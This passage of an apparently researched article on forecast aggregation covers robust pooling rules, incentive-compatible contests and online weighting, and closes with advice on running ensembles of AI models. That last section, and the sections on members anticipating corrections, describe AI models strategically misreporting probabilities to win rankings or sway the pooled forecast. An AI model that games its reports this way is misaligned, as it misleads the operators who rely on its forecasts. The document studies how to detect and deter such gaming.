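This correction works when h is known, but h can't be estimated from outcomes alone. In a regression of outcomes on the report and the consensus, hedging lowers the consensus's coefficient, while any evidence in the consensus that the member lacks raises it. A coefficient of zero could mean that the member doesn't hedge and the consensus adds nothing, or that the two effects cancel. Asking for the member's forecast before it sees the others avoids this problem.

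Slopes can also vary by type of question, as they did for Murphy's system. When each question source has enough questions, the natural remedy is to fit a separate slope for each source, with partial pooling. No slope can correct a member whose forecasts on dozens of related questions all rely on one election result, because the direction of its errors depends on an election that hasn't been decided yet.

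## Pooling when the distortion is unknown or responds to the rule

Dividing a report by an estimated slope works only if the member has a track record and its slope stays the same. For a model without a track record, the main protection is a pooling rule that limits how far any single report can move the pooled forecast. When members respond to the rule, the operator also has to change what they gain by misreporting.

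### How far one report can move the pool

Suppose four members report 0.40 and a fifth is nearly certain that the event will happen.

| Pooling rule | Fifth member reports 0.99 | Reports 0.999 | Reports 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean (drops the highest and lowest report) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
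| Log-odds mean with a factor of √3 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Log-odds mean after a cap of 0.95 on each report | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

In an ensemble of k members, one member can move the arithmetic mean by at most 1/k, or 20 percentage points with five members. The log-odds mean has no such limit. When the fifth member goes from 0.99 to 0.9999, the log-odds mean rises by 18 points, although that member's own forecast rises by only one. Extremizing makes this worse because the factor that compensates for missing information also amplifies the outlier.

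A cap helps only if it applies to each report before pooling. The Metaculus bot makers who use caps apply them to their final forecasts, and a cap of 0.95 there would leave the forecast of 0.86 unchanged. If each report is capped at 0.95, the factor of √3 gives a final forecast of 0.61.

The median's resistance to outliers is a drawback when an outlying forecast is based on real evidence. Suppose the right probability is 0.999 when the fifth member has real evidence and 0.40 when it has misread the question. The median then has a better expected Brier score than the extremized pool as long as such outliers are based on real evidence less than about 39% of the time. A member's record of extreme reports can help estimate that rate, but a new member has no record.

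### What robust rules cost

Medians and trimmed means discard information, which makes them noisier than the plain mean when every member is honest. For five equally good members with independent Gaussian noise in their log odds, the variance of the noise is 14% higher in the trimmed mean than in the plain mean, and 43% higher in the median.

Correlation reduces this penalty, because no rule removes the noise that all members share. The median's penalty falls to 7% when the correlation ρ is 0.5 and to 2% when it is 0.8. The results so far fit this pattern. For ten runs of one model in *AIA Forecaster*, the median did about as well as the arithmetic mean. In the Good Judgment crowds, whose members knew different things, averaging only the middle fifth of forecasts did much worse than the log-odds mean. Using a median for protection therefore loses little accuracy with runs of one model, but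 much more with a diverse crowd.

A median protects least when the members are runs of one model. If every member exaggerates with b = 2, so does the median, and a belief of 0.70 still becomes 0.84. A trimmed mean that drops one report at each end takes fewer extreme reports to distort than a median does. With three reports of 0.40 and two of 0.999, the trimmed mean is 0.60, while the median is 0.40.

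It makes sense to give each model one vote, however many times it is run. Suppose three runs of an overconfident model report 0.95, and two other models report 0.60 and 0.65. The median of all five reports is 0.95. Taking the median within each model first leaves 0.95, 0.60 and 0.65, whose median is 0.65. This method works only if the models don't share the distortion, and many older models shared a lean towards Yes.

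### Worst-case guarantees

One line of research looks for the pooling rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall, where shortfall is how much worse the rule does than someone who knows exactly how the experts' information relates to the outcome. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) studies this problem when the person pooling has no track record for the experts and doesn't know how their information overlaps. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) treats the search as a game in which the person pooling picks the rule and an adversary picks how the experts' information relates to the outcome. It gives a method for computing nearly optimal rules when the adversary has a finite list of options.

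That framework assumes honest experts. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) allows some to be adversaries. Each expert answers only yes or no. The truthful experts are all equally accurate, but nobody knows how strongly their errors are correlated. The adversaries know the outcome and everyone else's answer, and they can coordinate.

If the loss is the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, and there are k adversaries, the best rule is the trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest answers and averages the rest. Under squared loss, which the Brier score uses, the best rule also rises in a straight line between two flat ends, but those ends stay well away from 0 and 1. Both results require the share of adversaries to be small enough, and the worst-case loss depends mainly on that share, not on the number of experts.

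The flat ends show how expensive the guarantee is. Suppose the base rate is 50% and there are ten experts, each right 80% of the time if truthful. According to Guo and Kong's formula, these are the highest forecasts the rule ever gives:

| Adversaries among ten experts | Yes answers needed for the highest forecast | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.65 |

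If the experts were all truthful and their errors were independent, nine yes answers out of ten would justify a forecast above 0.999. The rule gives only 0.78 because it accounts for the possibility that the experts' errors coincide, as well as for the adversary. Using the rule requires knowing the base rate and the experts' accuracy. If neither is known, the forecast with the smallest worst-case squared loss is always 0.5, even without adversaries.

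Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, to which they added adversaries. When the adversaries always contradicted the majority, the squared-loss rule did best, a majority vote did almost as well, and the plain average got much worse as the number of adversaries grew. When a few adversaries answered at random, the plain average beat the robust rule, which was too conservative. An operator also has to guess the number of adversaries, and the worst-case loss grows roughly in proportion to the error in that guess.

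When experts report probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, a single adversary can defeat every rule in the worst case. Suppose one expert knows the answer, the others know nothing and report 0.50, and the adversary reports the opposite of the truth. Whatever the outcome, the reports consist of one 0, one 1 and many 0.50s. The correct extreme report can't be identified from the numbers alone, so a rule that uses only the numbers can do no better than 50%.

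The proof depends on the experts being anonymous. An operator who knows which model gave which report can check which one has usually been right, so the result supports keeping records rather than abandoning pooling. An adversary that knows the answer and wants to mislead is also a much worse threat than an overconfident model or a developer chasing a prize, so rules that guard against such an adversary will usually be too cautious for forecasters that are trying to be right or to win.

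*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes how this research has recently expanded to include experts who deviate from ideal behavior, such as those who neglect base rates. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) leaves the question of experts who want to influence the combined forecast for future work.

### When members anticipate the correction

A correction can become part of the incentive. Suppose a contest ranks members on their corrected forecasts, and each entrant thinks its best chance of winning is a corrected forecast with twice the log odds it believes. After each season, the organizer fits a new multiplier to the raw reports and announces it for the next season. This is what happens to a belief of 0.70:

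| Season | Announced multiplier | Report | Forecast after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.999 | 0.84 |

The organizer is always one season behind, because each new multiplier would have been right for the previous season's reports, but the entrants have already offset it. If the contest ranked the raw reports instead, the entrants would have no reason to change them, and the multiplier of 1/2 would restore 0.70 in the second season.

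Members paid by Brier score would offset the correction too if the payment depended on the corrected forecast. This does no harm while the multiplier stays the same. With a multiplier of 1/2, for example, a member that believes 0.70 reports 0.84, and the correction turns this back into 0.70. But the record then seems to confirm whatever multiplier the organizer announced. If the organizer had announced 2, the members would have hedged with b = 0.5, and a regression on their reports would have given 2 as the right multiplier.

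A member may also choose its report to move the pooled forecast. Suppose four members report 0.40, and the fifth, which estimates 0.70, tries to bring the pooled forecast to 0.70. With a log-odds mean, it has to report 0.997. If the organizer halves the pooled log odds to limit such behavior, it has to report 0.99996. Two members with different beliefs would move their reports in opposite directions until both reached the limits. With a median, the fifth member can't change the pooled forecast here, and with an arithmetic mean it can't raise the forecast above 0.52.

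Weighting members by rank creates another feedback loop. If the top member gets most of the weight next season, the ranking becomes a winner-take-all contest even without a prize. In the earlier example with coins that share a hidden bias, the honest forecaster finishes first about 4% of the time, so this rule would give most of the weight to a gambler in about 96% of contests.

Weights based on scores instead of ranks can still distort reports. One scheme sets each member's weight to its score divided by the total. Witkowski and colleagues show why this fails, using an example of two forecasters who both believe the probability is 0.90 and whose score is 1 minus the squared error. If both are honest, each has a weight of 0.50. If one reports 0.80 instead, its expected weight rises to 0.509. When the event doesn't happen, both scores are low, so a small advantage is a large share of the total,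 and hedging towards that outcome raises a forecaster's expected weight.

### Choosing a winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues fix the problem by subtracting scores instead of dividing them. In their *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism* (ELF), each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of winning. Once the outcome is known, forecaster i's chance becomes

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − average score of the others).

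These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. A forecaster's own report affects only its own score, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its expected score. Honest reporting is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do.

The forecaster in the earlier example, who believes 0.80 and faces a rival at 0.90, can raise their chance of winning an ordinary contest from 20% to 80% by reporting 0.95. Under ELF, they would estimate their chance of winning at 50.5% with an honest report and 49.4% with a report of 0.95.

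Those two percentages also show that a single lottery barely rewards accuracy. With ten entrants, a perfect forecaster wins only 20% of the time even if the other nine are always completely wrong. The second version, I-ELF, therefore holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%.

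I-ELF makes honest reporting optimal only if forecasters treat the questions as independent. When questions are related, an organizer can pick one at random and hold a single lottery on it. Honest reporting is then optimal however the questions are correlated, but adding questions no longer makes the best forecaster nearly certain to win.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, use less randomness and accept slightly dishonest reports. They choose the winner with probabilities proportional to

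e^(η × total score),

where η is a small positive number. A small η makes the chance of winning change almost in a straight line with the score on any one question, and on a straight line a proper score rewards honesty. They prove that reporting anything further than 4η from the belief is always worse than some closer report. With η = 0.025, no sensible forecaster misreports by more than ten percentage points.

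A simple case shows what each method gives up. Suppose every event has a probability of 75%. One forecaster always reports 0.75, and the other alternates between 0.61 and 0.89, which makes its expected Brier score worse by 0.02. If both report honestly, the better one wins this often:

| Questions | Highest total score wins | I-ELF | Frongillo and colleagues' rule, η = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 58% | 51% |
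| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 62% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 98% | 99% |

I-ELF needs about 70 times as many questions as the ordinary contest to be equally reliable. But the ordinary contest has this advantage only if forecasters report honestly, which it doesn't encourage them to do.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for large fields, their rule needs far fewer questions than I-ELF. The number grows with log n instead of n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. But their bound has a large constant. To be 95% sure of picking, from ten forecasters, one whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best, their bound is about 120,000 questions, compared with about 30,000 for I-ELF. Their bound is lower only with about 40 forecasters or more. Both bounds are upper limits and probably much too pessimistic, but they give an operator with ten models no reason to expect Frongillo and colleagues'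 rule to need fewer questions.

Even more questions are needed when their outcomes are related. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) allows each event to depend strongly on a block of up to b events and only weakly on the rest. Forecasters still have an incentive to report almost honestly, but the number of questions needed to guarantee this grows with b². Blocks of ten require about 100 times as many questions as blocks of one, and no number of questions is enough if one hidden factor affects them all.

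This loss of accuracy affects the choice of winner, not the pooled forecast. Witkowski and colleagues stress that an organizer who has collected honest reports can still combine them in any way. A company that wants good forecasts and doesn't much mind who wins the prize therefore loses very little.

### Weights that keep members honest

An ensemble that runs for years has to update its weights as outcomes arrive. The usual method multiplies each member's weight by a number that is smaller when the member's latest loss is larger, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

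*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that multiplicative weight updates reward misreporting even with a proper score. Suppose one expert believes 0.50 and at least two others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so the same improvement in score raises the expert's share of the total weight by more. The expert therefore gains by reporting more than 0.50. The distortion is small. With three experts and a learning rate of η = 1/3, the best report is about 0.525.

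Their remedy compares each member with the current pool:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (member's loss − weighted average loss)].

The weights add up to 1 without rescaling. If two members with equal weights report 0.90 and 0.60 and the event happens, their losses are 0.01 and 0.16. With η = 0.2, their weights become 0.5075 and 0.4925. A member's new weight decreases linearly with its own loss, so a member maximizes its expected weight on the next question by reporting its belief.

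Over T questions, the method's total loss is guaranteed to be at most 2√(T ln K) more than that of the best single member, where K is the number of members. For ten members and 267 questions, this allows an average gap of 0.19 per question, which is almost no protection. The method performed much better than this when Freeman and colleagues tested it on forecasts of American football games from FiveThirtyEight's public contest, with 267 games in a season. It did almost exactly as well as the ordinary method it modifies, although a third method, which doesn't guarantee honesty, beat both. The forecasters weren't competing for these weights, so the test shows that the change reduces accuracy only slightly, but not that it makes anyone more honest.

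The proof also assumes that members care only about their next weight. A member that plans further ahead can gain by misreporting, though in Freeman and colleagues' examples the gain is negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes this incentive with an online version of I-ELF. Before each new question, the method runs a new lottery for every past question. Each lottery picks one member at random and gives it a bad mark with a probability that rises with its loss on that question. The member with the fewest marks supplies the next forecast. A member therefore improves its chance of being chosen at any future date by keeping its expected losses low, which it does by reporting its beliefs.

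Requiring exact honesty weakens the guarantee more as the ensemble grows. The bound on the total gap grows roughly with √(TK) instead of √(T ln K), which, ignoring constants, makes it about twice as large for ten members and nearly five times as large for 100. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly honest method can avoid this. All these methods are also compared only with the best single member, whereas a good pool should beat every member.

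### Scoring members against their best peers

Contest organizers have been reluctant to use lotteries. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", proposes a contest without randomness. For each forecaster and question, it averages the forecasts of the peers who were most accurate on the other questions, then scores the forecaster by the squared distance between its report and that average. If an event with a probability of 5% happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a very poor score in an ordinary contest. Under WOMAC, if the best peers average 4%, that forecaster is scored on a difference of only two percentage points.

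Less noise in the scores should make skill easier to see, and data from two forecasting contests support this. One was a 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest with 50 questions and 1,683 people, and the other was a US government tournament with 58 questions and 304 people. In both, people's WOMAC scores on one set of questions predicted their Brier scores on the remaining questions better than their Brier scores on the first set did.

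The case for honesty is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium when the contest scores forecasters against the true probabilities, under assumptions that include independent questions and symmetric beliefs. They have no proof for scoring against peers' forecasts, but expect it to work because accurate peers should be close to the truth.

Averages tend to be too cautious, which undermines that expectation. To be close to a reference, a forecaster should report the value it expects the reference to have. Suppose its own probability is 0.80, and its peers are calibrated, have independent evidence and each report either 0.77 or 0.23. With a base rate of 50%, it should expect the peers to average 0.59, so it does better by reporting 0.59 than 0.80. The method can also use a fitted rule instead of a plain average, and extremizing the reference would reduce this incentive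 to hedge.

WOMAC would also have trouble with errors that AI models share. If the right probability is 0.30 and the best peers share a bias towards Yes and give 0.40, WOMAC penalizes the one model that gives 0.30. Ensembles are also much smaller than these crowds. The best reference group was about the top 5% of forecasters, which is less than one model in an ensemble of ten. WOMAC therefore looks more useful for finding skilled people in a large contest than for setting weights among a few models.

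### Running an ensemble of AI models

The honesty proofs cover anyone who chooses reports to win a prize or gain weight in the ensemble. That describes a developer better than a model, although training can affect a model's reports in a similar way, whether or not the model has aims. Applying the theory to models is still an inference, because none of these studies tested the methods on language models that had something to gain.

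The best-supported step is to score each model separately, on its raw report, with a proper rule. By definition, a model maximizes its expected score under such a rule by reporting its true belief, provided that the training method doesn't undo this, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. An operator that runs the models itself doesn't need a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organizers like single prizes because they attract publicity and are cheap to administer, and neither reason applies here.

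Outside developers are harder to keep honest. If a developer earns $1,000 times its average score, and a perfect score is 1, shading every forecast by ten percentage points costs it only $10. A high place on a public leaderboard could easily be worth more. Not publishing a ranking during the season therefore seems sensible, though this is also an inference.

The advice not to train on rank is an inference from contest theory, with some support from Gao and colleagues' proof that GRPO can turn group-dependent rewards into a tournament. The same reasoning applies to keeping only the top-scoring version of a model, which favors versions that gambled and got lucky. Averaging all the versions whose scores are too close to tell apart would weaken this effect.

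The operator should also reward each model for the accuracy of its own forecast, not the pooled one. Suppose three models each believe 0.70 and the right pooled forecast is 0.78. If the operator trains them on the score of their plain average, they may each learn to report 0.78. If the operator later adds an extremizing factor of 1.5, the pooled forecast overshoots to 0.87. However, separate rewards give up the extra weight that people put on private evidence when Peker paid them for the group's accuracy. An operator who does train the models jointly should test the whole system after changing either the models or the pooling rule.

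The operator needs to re-estimate the slopes regularly, using questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs and were not used in earlier fits. The statistical reasons for this are well established. The operator should also change the rule only between seasons, so that each record reflects a single set of incentives, though this is an inference. Keeping the factor secret is a weak substitute, because a developer who sees all the reports and the pooled forecast can often work it out from one question.

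The operator can look for sudden shifts without waiting for outcomes. Suppose the distance of a member's forecasts from zero in log odds averages 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the member's slope rises by a quarter, the average rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 1.0. With 200 independent questions before the change and 200 after it, the difference in averages is about 3.3 standard errors. Estimating the slope from outcomes with a standard error of 0.1 would typically take several hundred resolved questions.

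A shift in a member's reports might come from easier questions or better evidence rather than distortion. The operator can check by running the old and new versions of the model on the same questions with the same articles. Until the member has a new track record, capping its reports before pooling limits the damage from a wrong slope.
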